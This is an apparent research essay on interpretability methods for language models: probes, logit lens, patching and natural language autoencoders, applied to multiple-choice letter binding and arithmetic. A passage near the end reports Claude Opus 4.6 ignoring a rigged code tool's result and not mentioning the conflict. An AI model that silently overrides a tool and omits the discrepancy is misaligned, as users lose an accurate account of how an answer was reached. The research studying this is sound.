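A model cannot answer every question by judging each option at the end of its text, because attention only reaches backwards and the vector there cannot depend on later text. Suppose a problem asks which option is closest to a shop's net sales, and lists 150, 155 and 160. The vector at the end of "150" cannot depend on whether a closer number follows. If the prompt lists the options before the problem, the vectors at the options cannot depend on the problem, so they cannot indicate which option solves it. To answer such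 questions, a model must compare or evaluate the options at a later position.

This argument does not rule out a correct-answer feature when the question comes first and each option can be judged separately, as in most benchmarks. The patching results are evidence that models use such a feature in that setting. But a probe for it may miss a choice that the model makes by comparing options.

### Earlier work on binding

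Researchers had separated knowing an answer from naming its letter before the two-stage study. Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, tested three sizes of Google DeepMind's Chinchilla on MMLU. The 7-billion-parameter model got 26 per cent right, close to guessing, when they scored the option letters, and 32 per cent when they scored the text of the options. The 70-billion-parameter model got 68 per cent with letters and 65 per cent with text. A model can therefore have some knowledge of the answer even when its curve in the lettered format is flat.

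In the larger model, researchers found two kinds of attention heads, the units that make up an attention layer. "Content gatherers" carried information from the correct option's text to the last position. "Correct letter" heads then attended to that option's label and raised its logit. These heads seemed to rely partly on the option's place in the list and partly on the particular letters. A simplified description of their attention worked well for the labels A to D, but recovered only a third to a half of the effect when the researchers used random capital letters instead.

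Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *Answer, Assemble, Ace*, compared patching with the lens. They ran Olmo 7B Instruct, a 32-layer open model, on pairs of prompts that placed the correct answer under different letters. Replacing the vector at the last position changed the answer when done at layer 24 or later. The lens showed the largest increases in the chosen letter's score at layers 26 and 29. So even at the answer position, the score rose most after the vector already held the information that determined the answer.

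When the options were labeled Q, Z, R and X, the lens first gave higher scores to A, B, C or D, which were not in the prompt, and switched to the correct label at layer 29. Patching between prompts with letters and prompts with digits, with the correct answer in the same position, also pointed to layer 29. Wiegreffe and colleagues suggest that layer 24 may encode the answer's position and layer 29 the label at that position. The benchmark *MIB* (2025) later tested a similar hypothesis by exchanging internal features between runs. Wong and colleagues cite *MIB* as evidence that models use an option's position to look up its label.

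The colour-copying task comes from the same work by Wiegreffe and colleagues, who used it to measure binding with little need for knowledge. An Olmo base model's accuracy on it rose from near random to nearly perfect between 80,000 and 100,000 training steps. Before then, the model's lettered scores on any subject would have been weak evidence of what it knew.

### Preferences for letters and symbols

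Binding can also fail more with some labels than with others. In *Option Symbol Matters*, Yang, Jian and Li (2025) changed only the labels on three benchmarks and found accuracy gaps of about 10 percentage points on average. The table shows percentage accuracy on RACE-Middle, a reading-comprehension test with four options per question.

| Model | A–D | i–iv | 1–4 | x1–x4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 46.9 | 26.0 | 39.1 | 49.5 |
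| LLaMA2-70B | 83.8 | 80.1 | 82.9 | 84.5 |
| LLaMA3-8B | 78.5 | 65.7 | 76.7 | 77.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 80.4 | 54.5 | 79.3 | 79.0 |

Mistral's accuracy fell 25.9 points when roman numerals replaced letters as the option labels, and LLaMA2-7B's fell almost to chance. The largest model was the least affected. In LLaMA2-7B, the attention heads most responsible for the differences attended almost entirely to the labels, and switching them off slightly improved accuracy. These are older models, but in the Hard Decision Layer study, Qwen3-4B lost no accuracy with roman numerals, although its curve changed shape.

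Models can also favour one letter within a set. Wiegreffe and colleagues found that the lens showed a fairly strong preference for "A" at layer 20 of Qwen 2.5 1.5B, whichever letter the model finally chose. Such a preference can make accuracy jump even when the signal for the correct letter grows gradually. Suppose a model favours "A" by 2 logits on every prompt, and the signal for the correct letter grows by 0.1 at each layer. Until the signal exceeds 2, "A" always ranks first, and accuracy is 25 per cent if the correct answers are spread evenly over four letters. At the first layer where the signal exceeds 2, accuracy rises to 100 per cent.

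The winner's average rank helps detect this effect. In the example, even a weak signal puts the correct letter second whenever it is not "A", so the average rank before the jump is 1.75. Qwen3-4B's rank of 2.42 on CommonsenseQA does not fit this explanation. Mistral's ranks before its jumps were between 1.86 and 2.09, so a constant preference might account for part of them.

### Has anyone tested this on mathematics?

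The two-stage result has not been established for mathematical problems. Wong and colleagues tested only questions about school science and colours. *MIB* includes arithmetic, but its arithmetic problems are direct sums such as 17 + 25, without answer options or letters.

In the nearest test, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026, *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs*) trained probes at every layer to predict the correct option on MathQA, a set of mathematical word problems. The probes read the last position before the answer. For Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B, accuracy stayed close to the 0.24 obtained by always choosing the most common correct label. For Qwen2.5-7B, it rose from around layer 20 to a peak of 0.35, 11 points above that baseline. On SciQ, a set of science questions, the same model's peak was 69 points above the baseline.

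This does not show that the models failed to choose an option. The probes were used to predict the correct answer, not the model's own, so they would also do badly if a model had firmly chosen a wrong answer. Wang and colleagues did not shuffle the labels or patch any vectors, and they read only one position, so their results cannot distinguish choosing an answer from naming its letter.

In another experiment, the researchers replaced the correct MathQA option with "none of the above", which then became the right answer. For most of the six models tested, this lowered accuracy much more than adding "none of the above" as an extra wrong option. A model that had calculated 156 before reading the options should choose "none of the above" when 156 is missing. The drop could mean that the models were instead picking the most plausible number in the list, but they might also avoid "none of the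 above" because it is rarely correct in their training text.

Researchers could properly test the two-stage account on arithmetic with the matched pencil problems, in which each place in the list is correct once. They could shuffle the letters in each version, probe for the correct place after the last option, and use the lens to read the letter at the answer position. If the place became decodable in the middle layers and the letter only later, the account would extend to arithmetic. To look for the calculation itself, they would have to read the tokens at the end of the problem, before the model has seen any options or letters.

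## Decodable, used, known

In the letter-binding experiments, a probe could decode which option the model would choose, but patching that signal at one position did not change the letter it gave. The third step of the usual inference is that the model represents 156 as the answer, and the fourth is that it has worked that answer out. Both steps need evidence about what the model does with the information.

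### Three claims of rising strength

An answer may be:

- *decodable*, if some stated readout recovers it from the state, on problems that played no part in training the readout;
- *used*, if changing it in the state changes the output to match;
- *known*, if the state also works as a belief does, guiding the output across different wordings and tasks and agreeing with whatever else the model treats as true.

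Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy showed early on, in *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020), that a property can be decodable without being used. They trained models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and probes recovered grammatical properties that the task did not require. Much of this information came from the pretrained word vectors the models started with. In synthetic tasks, probes recovered such properties well above chance even when those properties varied randomly.

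An answer can also be used without being known. Suppose a prompt asks the model to solve the pencil problem as a pupil who forgets to subtract the returns, and the model outputs 168. A probe might decode 168 from the model's state, and replacing that information might change the output. But the model doesn't take 168 to be the shop's net sales, and it might still answer 156 when asked the question normally.

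Even knowing the answer does not imply calculation, because a model may remember it.

### How a probe can do the sum itself

Suppose the vector at the last position holds the number of boxes, b, in one coordinate and the number of returned pencils, r, in another. The model has copied the two numbers there and done no arithmetic. A linear probe trained to predict net sales only needs the weights 24 and −1:

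24 × 7 + (−1) × 12 = 156

The probe has learned the rule, so it is right for every b and r, including numbers absent from its training problems. Testing it on new problems, the usual safeguard against memorisation, therefore doesn't help here. If the box size also varies, the probe has to multiply two numbers. A linear probe cannot do this with plain coordinates, but it can add the numbers' logarithms if the vector encodes them.

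Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how much a probe itself contributes to its accuracy. Their probes assigned parts of speech to words, using vectors from ELMo, a 2018 language model. For comparison, they trained the same probes on a control task that gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag, which stayed the same at every occurrence. A probe can succeed at this only by memorising each word's tag. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

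| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The three probes are almost equally accurate on the real tags, but the large one can learn nearly any labelling of words. Selectivity can also rank layers differently from accuracy. The linear probe was more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6 per cent), but less selective (26.0 against 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer. A probe's accuracy may likewise vary with depth partly because the probe can recognise its input more easily at some layers than at others.

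However, selectivity does not solve this problem for arithmetic. If each pair of numbers had a random answer, a probe with the weights 24 and −1 would fail on new pairs, so it would look highly selective even though it had done all the arithmetic itself. A better control would train the same kind of probe on a quantity that the problem does not ask for, such as 24b + 3r. If the probe recovers this quantity as accurately as the answer, its success with the answer is not evidence that the model has calculated anything. If it recovers the answer much more accurately, that is some evidence that the model has.

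### The answer is already in the prompt

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, objected to the whole distinction between extracting information and learning a task. They treated probing as an estimate of mutual information, the amount by which knowing a state R reduces uncertainty about a label T:

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

H(T) is the uncertainty about the label, in bits, and H(T | R) is what remains once the state is known. In the matched pencil set, the four answers are equally likely, so H(T) is 2 bits. The prompt determines the answer, so it carries both bits before the first layer runs. Processing can lose this information but not add to it. A state that preserves the numbers and their relations still carries 2 bits, whether or not the model has calculated the answer. Pimentel and colleagues concluded that researchers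 should always use the most accurate probe, however complex, because it gives the best estimate of the information in the state.

In this sense, the claim that a state "contains the answer" is almost uninformative. It is somewhat more informative when made about a single position, because the first vector at the end of the prompt represents only the last token and carries no information about the answer until attention brings the numbers there. But a rise in probe accuracy at that position may show only that the numbers have arrived.

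Calculation does change how easily a simple readout can extract the answer, and Pimentel and colleagues called for a formal definition of this ease. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) offered one. It replaces accuracy with the number of bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who already has the vectors. A probe that is hard to learn therefore requires more bits, even if it ends up accurate. This measure suits the question about depth better than accuracy does, since an answer the model has already calculated should take fewer bits to transmit than one the probe has to compute.

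These arguments, made several years ago about grammar, remain unsettled. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a method in which the language model itself assigns the tags in response to a learned prompt. It scored 74.5 per cent on random tags, only 19.8 points below its score on real ones. That made it the least selective probe in the comparison, although another of the paper's tests suggested the opposite. The paper therefore questioned whether success on a control task comes only from the probe, since the model's own representations may also help with random labels. Barez and colleagues still present control tasks as the standard baseline.

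### Probes for the steps of a solution

Wording and position are more obvious alternative explanations to rule out when a probe is applied to a model's written reasoning. Jeong, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested these explanations in *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought* for eight types of reasoning operation, including recalling a formula, algebraic manipulation and arithmetic. GPT-5 labelled passages in the models' solutions to mathematical problems, and its labels agreed with the majority of human annotators on 64 of 84 sampled passages. The researchers then compared classifiers given only a passage's position, only its words, or the model's internal vectors. The scores are areas under the ROC curve, where guessing gives 0.5.

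| Model | Position | Words | Internal vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.718 | 0.849 | 0.937 |
| Gemma4-31B | 0.751 | 0.802 | 0.899 |

For a third model, Qwen2.5-7B, the vectors outperformed the words by only 0.041. The probes also remained accurate when passages contained vocabulary typical of a different operation, and when the researchers compared only passages from similar positions.

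These controls make it unlikely that the probes rely on a few giveaway words. But the text-only classifiers ignored word order, so a better text classifier might match the probes. GPT-5 assigned the labels from the text, so the text must contain the information that determines them. The type of operation is therefore just easier to extract from the internal vectors.

Decoding an operation from a model's state does not show that the model performed it correctly. Jeong and colleagues applied probes trained on correct solutions to incorrect ones from Qwen3-8B. The probes scored 0.955 on passages with a factual error, such as faulty arithmetic, and 0.971 on comparable passages without one. A probe that detects "arithmetic" in the state may therefore be detecting the kind of sentence the model is writing.

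Formatting can mislead in a similar way. *Out of Distribution, Out of Luck* (Dontsov, Korznikov and colleagues, 2026) studied a model that grades the steps of mathematical solutions, and found 50 internal features that responded more to text from reasoning models than to other text. Forty of them responded to things like whitespace and punctuation.

### What ablation and patching add

Activation patching and ablation are two ways to test whether a model uses information. Ablation removes a component's output, usually by setting it to zero or to its average over many prompts, and measures how much worse the model performs.

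Either method can mislead if information reaches the output by two routes, for example if two attention heads both carry evidence for 156 to the last position.

| Intervention | One head is enough | Both heads are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Remove one head's output from a normal run | No change | 156 loses |
| Restore one head's output in a run that lacks both | 156 wins | No change |

Ablating two heads one at a time makes both look unimportant if either is enough on its own, and so does restoring them one at a time if both are needed. A null result from a single intervention, like the one in the letter-binding experiments, is therefore weak evidence that the model does not use something.

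An intervention can also create a state that no prompt would produce. Suppose the first coordinate of a vector is 1 when the answer is 156 and −1 when it is 180, but later layers respond only to the second coordinate, which is 0 in both runs. A probe could separate the runs perfectly along the diagonal direction (1, 1). Copying the diagonal component from the 156 run into the 180 run turns (−1, 0) into (0, 1), which changes the second coordinate and may switch the output to 156. The patch would seem to show that the model uses the direction the probe found, although neither coordinate carries the answer to the output in an ordinary run. Copying the whole vector would expose the mistake, because it gives (1, 0) and has no effect on the output.

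Even a valid patching experiment does not show that the patched vector carries the answer, since copying the problem's numbers can have the same effect. For example, researchers could patch the vector from a problem with 9 boxes and 36 returned pencils, where the answer is 180, into the original problem with 7 boxes and 12 returned. If the model then answers 180, the vector may have carried either that answer or the numbers 9 and 36, which later layers used to calculate it.

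| What the copied vector supplies | Expected output |
|---|---|
| The answer | 180 |
| The number of boxes | 9 × 24 − 12 = 204 |
| The number of returned pencils | 7 × 24 − 36 = 132 |
| Both numbers | 9 × 24 − 36 = 180 |

The first and last rows match, but they would differ if the shop in the receiving problem sold another 12 pencils instead of taking them back. Copied numbers would then give 9 × 24 + 36 = 252, while a copied answer would still give 180. This test works unless the vector also carries the instruction to subtract, so it is best to try vectors from several positions and layers.

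### Correct states behind wrong answers

Some researchers report that models can hold the right answer internally but output a wrong one. In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) asked LLaMA, Qwen and Gemma models of up to 9 billion parameters how often a letter occurs in a word. The correct answers to their 10,000 prompts were evenly split between 1, 2 and 3. The models had to answer immediately and scored close to 33 per cent, the level expected from guessing. Qwen and Gemma models mostly answered "1" whatever the word.

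However, linear probes on the word's last token recovered the count with over 80 per cent accuracy at most layers. The researchers conclude that the models often compute the correct count and that late layers suppress it.

The evidence for the first part is weaker than it looks. The researchers tested the probes on words that were not in their training data, and argue that this makes control tasks unnecessary. This rules out memorised words, but a probe could still do the counting itself. If the state encodes that the second and third letters of "apple" are both "p", a linear probe trained to count "p" can add the two facts. It would help to know whether a probe can read the count of "l" just as well when the question is about "p". If it can, the state probably holds the spelling and not an answer.

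The two accuracies are also hard to compare because the probes' classes included words without the letter, and the number of classes depended on the letter. For a rare letter, a probe might only have to distinguish one occurrence from none.

To measure suppression, the researchers used the logit lens at each layer to calculate the probability of the model's chosen answer minus that of the correct one. In Qwen2.5-3B, the final layer raised the probability of the habitual answer by about 30 per cent. But they calculated the gap only for prompts that the model got wrong, so it had to be positive by the final layer. The gap could open because a wrong answer gained probability, even if the correct one never had a high probability.

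Patching gives some independent support for suppression. Copying the output of one final-layer attention head from a run that favoured the correct count into another run made the second run favour that count less, by about 10 to 15 per cent of the difference between the two runs. Datta and colleagues found no attention layer that strongly restored the correct answer, as one would expect if the information travels by many weak routes or if little of it reaches the output.

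In *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Ye, Loffgren and colleagues (2026) report a starker case. They gave Gemma-2-9B strings of brackets and asked for the next closing bracket. A probe decoded the number of open brackets with 82.0 per cent accuracy, but the model answered none of the problems correctly.

That probe may only have picked up what the text stated, because it used the vectors at the ends of written steps that gave the depth outright, as in "stack depth is 2". Depth also does not determine which type of bracket to close, so it is not enough to give the answer. A score of exactly zero, with only a few types of bracket to choose from, suggests a problem with the output format or the scoring.

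The same study makes a more useful comparison on PrOntoQA, a set of true-or-false logic problems. Ye and colleagues altered a step in a written solution, cut off everything after it, and measured how much the model's preference for the correct answer fell, as a percentage of the original preference. They call this normalised logit difference decay (NLDD). A negative value means the altered reasoning strengthened the model's preference for the correct answer.

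| Model | Probe accuracy | Task accuracy | NLDD |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 91.7 | 100.0 | 84.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 91.8 | 100.0 | 20.6 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 91.7 | 99.0 | −52.5 |

The probes decoded the final truth value almost equally well in all three models, so their accuracy did not reflect the large differences in how much the models depended on the written steps. The similar accuracies could also come from the shared problems, for instance if one answer is much more common than the other. The reported results include no baseline for always choosing the more common answer.

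### When a state counts as a belief

A probe trained on human labels can only find what the labels describe. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to find a model's own view of what is true without any labels. Their method works as follows:

1. Write each statement in two versions, such as "The shop sold 156 pencils, net of returns" followed by "True" in one and "False" in the other.
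2. Record the model's state for each, and subtract the average of all the "True" states or all the "False" states, so that the added word alone does not separate them.
3. Train a probe p to give a probability to each version, x⁺ and x⁻, while minimising

[p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min(p(x⁺), p(x⁻))²

The first term makes the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its denial. The second prevents the probe from giving 0.5 to both. Across six models and ten question-answering datasets, the method was on average 4 percentage points more accurate than the models' direct answers.

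Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) objected in *Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery* that other features besides truth have this structure. Suppose the prompt mentions that a pupil called Alice thinks the answer is 168. A probe that tracks whether Alice would agree gives 1 to one version of each statement and 0 to the other, so its loss is zero. Farquhar and colleagues proved that arbitrary features can satisfy the formula equally well. In their experiments, probes picked up a character's stated opinion, or random words added to the prompts, when these were more prominent than the truth.

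In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), Herrmann and Levinstein proposed four conditions that an internal representation should meet before anyone calls it a belief. They can also serve as a test of layer-wise option scores:

- *Accuracy.* The representation should be right about things that the model can be expected to know. A layer-wise accuracy curve measures this directly, provided that matched options rule out other cues.

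- *Coherence.* The representation should respect logical relations. If 156 leads, "13 dozen" should lead when it takes 156's place, and "more than 160" should fail. Option scores seldom show this, because they only rank the listed strings against one another.

- *Uniformity.* One readout should work across subjects and formats. The Hard Decision Layer results count against this, since Qwen3-4B's accuracy after the jump depended on whether the labels were letters or roman numerals.

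- *Use.* The representation should guide what the model does. At the last layer this holds trivially, because the option score is the output. At any earlier layer it takes an intervention to establish it, and evidence that the tuned lens mostly reads features that matter in ordinary text does not settle the case of arithmetic.

A rising curve therefore bears on only one of the four conditions, and even then only if the options are well controlled.

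### Whether a model has private knowledge of its mathematics

If a model knows it can solve a problem, one might expect its own state to reveal this better than another model's state. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Masked by Consensus* with three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. They recorded each model's vector at the last token of each question, before the model had written anything. They then trained linear probes on these vectors to predict whether a target model would answer correctly. Some probes used the target's own vectors, and others used those of another model given the same question.

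Across all questions, other models' vectors usually predicted the target model's success about as well as its own did. But pairs of models were both right or both wrong on 75 to 80 per cent of questions, so a probe could predict one model's success from signs of another's. The researchers therefore retested the unchanged probes only on questions where one model was right and the other wrong.

The table gives the area under the ROC curve for the target's own vectors minus the best result from another model's vectors, averaged over layers. It includes a larger model that the researchers added as a further check. Asterisks mark statistically significant differences.

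| Target model | Mintaka (facts) | TriviaQA (facts) | HotpotQA (facts) | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.023 | 0.034* | 0.025* | −0.010 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.032* | 0.018* | 0.020* | −0.011 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.016 | 0.015* | 0.015* | −0.004 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.000 | 0.022* | 0.015* | −0.009 |

The advantage on factual questions is small but fairly consistent, and it grew with depth starting around layers 10 to 15. On MATH, which contains competition problems, there was no advantage at any depth. On GSM1K, which contains school-level word problems, other models' vectors did better at most layers, although the models disagreed on only 142 to 216 of those questions. The researchers infer that a problem's structure determines its difficulty, and that any model reading the problem can detect this.

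Much of the signal on MATH may come from the topic. With each question reduced to its nouns and named entities, probes kept 75.6 per cent of their advantage over guessing, probably because words such as "eigenvalue" indicate how hard a problem is. On GSM1K, the same reduction left the probes at chance. Predicting success does not require knowing the answer in either case, just as a teacher can often tell which questions a class will get wrong before solving any of them.

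Accurately predicting whether a model will solve a mathematical problem is therefore poor evidence that the model has private information. However, the contrast with factual questions may also be due to the length of the answers. The models answered factual questions in at most 32 tokens, but had up to 2,048 tokens to write out their mathematical solutions. Whether a long solution succeeds may depend on steps the model has not yet taken when the probe reads its state. Ashuach and colleagues did not test immediate mathematical answers, which layer-wise option scoring examines, so a model might still have private information about a sum it completes in a single pass.

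## When an arithmetic answer becomes readable and when it is computed

Direct arithmetic is the easiest place to check what a readout measures. For a prompt such as "306 + 136 =", researchers know the operands, the operation and the right answer, and there are no options or letters to affect the scores. When they apply a lens, a probe and an intervention to the same kind of problem, the first layer at which each method detects the answer often differs.

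### An older model through the lens

Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026), in *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs*, applied the logit lens to GPT-NeoX-20B, a 44-layer open model from 2022. They used only numbers up to 520, so that each took a single token, and read the residual stream after the attention update and after the MLP update in every layer. The model got 97 per cent of sums right when no number was above 99, and 79 per cent of larger sums.

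On small sums, the correct result appeared as early as layer 26 and consistently ranked first from around layers 32 to 34. On larger sums, it appeared around layers 35 to 40, and its probability rose sharply only at the last layer, 44. Number tokens in general appeared much earlier, holding 87 to 99 per cent of the probability after the attention updates at layers 9, 12, 14 and 21.

Baeumel and colleagues suggest that the early numbers show the model recognising an arithmetic task, but their results for a second model, GPT-2 XL, are a reason for caution. Its lens readings contained number tokens from the first layer, before the model could have identified the task, and it got 8 per cent of the small sums right and none of the larger ones.

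The lens also revealed the numbers being added. On larger sums, the first number ranked top after some attention update in 49 per cent of problems and the second in 45 per cent, on average around layer 21. Usually only one of the two appeared, and neither ranked top after any MLP update. The researchers infer that the model works like a function, loading one number explicitly and transforming an implicit representation of the other into the result. On problems with three numbers, such as 75 + 16 − 48, accuracy was at most 12 per cent. No more than one of the numbers appeared in 62 per cent of these problems, so the researchers suggest that the model failed because too little of the input had reached the last position.

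Their own subtraction results make that explanation doubtful. On larger subtractions, the first number reached the top rank in 43 per cent of problems and the second in 32 per cent, so neither did in at least 25 per cent. Yet the model got 95 per cent of the problems right, so it must have solved at least 20 per cent of them without either number reaching the top rank. The answer depends on both numbers, so the model was using information that the lens did not show.

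### Swapping the inputs

Baeumel and colleagues used interchange interventions, a form of activation patching, to test when the inputs reach the last position. In a problem such as 78 + 62, they replaced one layer's attention output at the last token with the corresponding output from a problem that differed in one element, such as 78 + 93 or 78 − 62.

They concluded that attention in layers 12 to 19 brings the inputs to the last position. Swapping the operator only at layer 14 lowered the probability of the correct result by more than 30 per cent. On the larger sums, however, the plus sign did not appear reliably through the lens until layer 37. The operator therefore affected the output 23 layers before it became readable, although attention may have brought it to the last position more than once.

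This experiment doesn't show when the model has computed the sum, because swapping "62" for "93" changes the result even if all the adding happens later. The calculation could have finished anywhere in the more than 20 layers between the arrival of the inputs and the final rise in the lens curve. GPT-NeoX-20B is also four years old, and Baeumel and colleagues say others should check whether the findings hold for current models.

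### A probe that runs ahead of the lens

In a newer model, a linear probe could identify the answer several layers before the lens could. In *The Shape of Addition*, Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-4B, a 36-layer model, 10,000 problems that each added three ten-digit numbers. Qwen's tokeniser gives every digit its own token, so they could examine each digit of the answer separately. Through layer 23, both the probe and the lens were near chance. From layer 24, the probe identified the correct digit more than 90 per cent of the time according to the paper's text, or more than 80 per cent according to a figure caption. The lens's accuracy stayed low until about layer 30 and then caught up.

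Wen and colleagues conclude that the model has resolved the arithmetic by layer 24 and moves the answer into output coordinates from layer 30. The later move is plausible, since basis mismatch would produce such a delay. But the claim that the arithmetic is resolved by layer 24 needs more evidence, because a linear probe could reach the reported accuracy by computing the last step itself.

Each digit of the answer depends on r, the last digit of the column's sum, and c, the carry from the columns to its right. If a column contains 4, 9 and 2, the sum is 15 and r is 5, so a carry of 1 makes the answer's digit 6. Suppose the vector holds r and c but the model has not yet combined them. A linear probe can add them and choose the digit closest to the total. It is wrong only when r + c reaches 10 and the correct digit wraps round to 0 or 1. Since r is equally likely to be any digit, this happens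 with probability c/10. The average carry when adding three numbers is about 1, so the probe would be right about 90 per cent of the time even if the model never computed the digit.

The column sum, the carry and the final digit all became much easier to decode at layer 24, so the layer-by-layer results cannot establish the order in which the model computed them. The jump may partly reflect information arriving from other positions. Small neural-network probes were also near chance on the digits before layer 24, although they might have been able to add the column themselves if its digits had been available. When Wen and colleagues examined attention and MLP outputs separately, decoding of the carry improved more sharply in the attention outputs.

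They intervened only at the final layer. They found the direction that separates states with a 4 and a carry of 1 from states with a 5 and a carry of 2, and pushed individual states along it. This switched the output between 4 and 5, and states that had produced wrong answers switched after a smaller push than states that had produced right ones. Because changing a final-layer state directly changes the logits, the experiment doesn't show whether later layers use the information the probe reads between layers 24 and 29.

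### Four measurements of one multiplication

Experiments on Qwen2.5-7B, a 28-layer open model, come closer to a full comparison. They began with an independent researcher who wanted to know how it multiplies 7 by 24, which is also the first step of the pencil problem. The researcher used a natural language autoencoder, a tool that translates internal vectors into text. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe how it works:

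1. A verbaliser, which starts as a copy of the model under study, receives a single internal vector and writes a description of it.
2. A reconstructor, which starts as a second copy, reads only the description and tries to reproduce the vector.
3. Training rewards the verbaliser for descriptions that lead to a close reconstruction, and adjusts the reconstructor to reduce its error.

Both copies first train on text summaries, which makes the descriptions readable, but the training objective doesn't require them to be true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions contain false claims at a substantial rate, and advise readers to trust recurring themes more than specific details.

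The autoencoder for Qwen reads layer 20. Qwen writes 168 one digit at a time, and the autoencoder's description changed with each digit. It mentioned 9 × 12 = 108 for the "1", 2 × 8 = 16 for the "6", and 12 × 14 = 168 for the "8". Each of these results has the right digit in the right place, counting from the left. Across the multiplications tested, the corresponding digit of the described result matched Qwen's output 90.5 per cent of the time, against about 15 per cent when the researcher shuffled the pairs.

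This looks like good evidence that Qwen has the answer by layer 20, although the logit lens gave the output digit a very low probability there. Members of Anthropic's interpretability team responded with a patching experiment on similar prompts, which prompted the researcher to train a linear probe at each layer. The layer 20 probe predicted the output digit correctly only 50.8 per cent of the time. The table combines the results.

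| Measurement | Layer 5 | Layer 20 | Layers 22 to 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | About as confident as at layer 20 | 50.8% correct | Not reported |
| Autoencoder's description | Not available | 90.5% matching | Not available |
| Patching in another answer | Not reported | Very little effect | Effect rises, and levels off by layer 24 |
| Logit lens | Not reported | Very low probability | Barely starts to rise |

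The patching experiment averaged the vectors from many prompts that share an answer, such as 7 × 24, 8 × 21 and 12 × 14 for 168. Averaging mostly removes the particular numbers being multiplied and keeps what the prompts have in common. If patching in the average for 168 makes the model output 168, the vector more likely carries the answer than the numbers needed to calculate it. This reasoning is weaker for an answer such as 178, which has few factorisations. The team also tried averages for single digits and vectors from single prompts, and found similar timing.

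At layer 20, replacing the vectors at the answer positions hardly changed the output, so those vectors did not yet determine it. Later attention layers could still bring in information from the original numbers. By layer 24 the vectors did determine the output, although the lens's readout had barely begun to change. The probe and the autoencoder were therefore partly ahead of the model's own calculation, and the lens was behind it.

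A probe can predict an answer before the model has computed it, because the probe can do some of the arithmetic itself. This probably explains the probe's confidence at layer 5, where attention may have passed along some information about the numbers but the model is unlikely to have multiplied them. At layer 20, the correct digit was among the probe's top three predictions 90 per cent of the time. A verbaliser only had to choose among a few candidates and, as a whole language model, it can do simple multiplication itself.

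Some evidence suggests that the verbaliser was reading Qwen's calculation and not just doing its own. In 137 cases where Qwen produced a wrong digit, the verbaliser's description matched the wrong digit 88 times and the correct one once. If it had calculated the digits independently and accurately, it would have been right more often. However, the verbaliser started as a copy of Qwen, so it might make the same mistakes, and some of the wrong digits may have followed from an earlier error in the text.

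Editing the descriptions gave weaker support. The researcher changed every "6" in a description to "7", reconstructed a vector from the edited text and put it into Qwen. Such edits produced the intended digit only about 5 per cent of the time. This fits the patching result, in which even real vectors from other prompts had little effect at layer 20. If that layer already held the finished digit and the reconstruction were accurate, we would expect the edits to succeed more often.

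### Do the descriptions reveal the working?

Another group tested whether these autoencoders can show how a model solves harder problems in a single pass. They used about 900 competition problems for school pupils and the public autoencoders for Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B. The models had to answer immediately, and language-model graders then judged whether the description of the last vector before the answer mentioned a sensible method, useful intermediate values or a coherent route to the output.

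Some descriptions included steps of the calculation. For example, when Gemma had to find the slope of the line through (6, 9) and (−1, −5), the description mentioned the formula, the intermediate value 14/7 and the answer 2. But most descriptions were noisy, and few were coherent. Of 763 wrong answers from Gemma, only two had descriptions that clearly pointed to a particular mistake.

On one of those two problems, Gemma reached the correct answer after the mistaken idea was edited out of the description and the resulting vector was used to steer it. The same method corrected Gemma's answers on 11 of 65 promising problems, but using a vector made for another, randomly chosen problem corrected 10. Disturbing Gemma's activations seems to have been enough to change the answer, so the correction did not show that the description had identified the cause of the mistake.

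The results may be poor because the verbaliser infers the problem and the output from the vector, then invents plausible steps between them. The answer may also not have formed yet at the autoencoder's layer, about two-thirds of the way through the model. Preliminary probes predicted the first token of Gemma's answer about 80 per cent of the time at the last layer, but at the autoencoder's layer they did no better than always guessing "1". Most of the problems were also too hard for the models (Gemma solved 15 per cent and Llama 18 per cent), so there may often have been little sound reasoning to find.

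Fraser-Taliente and colleagues got a clearer result in a case where they checked the descriptions with a second method. They asked Claude Opus 4.6 an arithmetic question whose answer was 491 and told it to use a code tool, which they had rigged to return 492. The model answered 491 and didn't mention the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer before calling the tool. An attribution graph, which estimates how much each internal feature contributes to an output, supported this. Features for "ends with 91" were active at the tokens of the original question, and the model's output depended more on this earlier answer than on the tool's result.

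The usual layer-wise scoring curve tracks only the position just before the answer. If a model computes the answer while processing the question, attention can copy the result to that position in a later layer. The curve would then rise at the layer where the result arrives, which may not be the layer where the model computed it.

### What the model might be calculating

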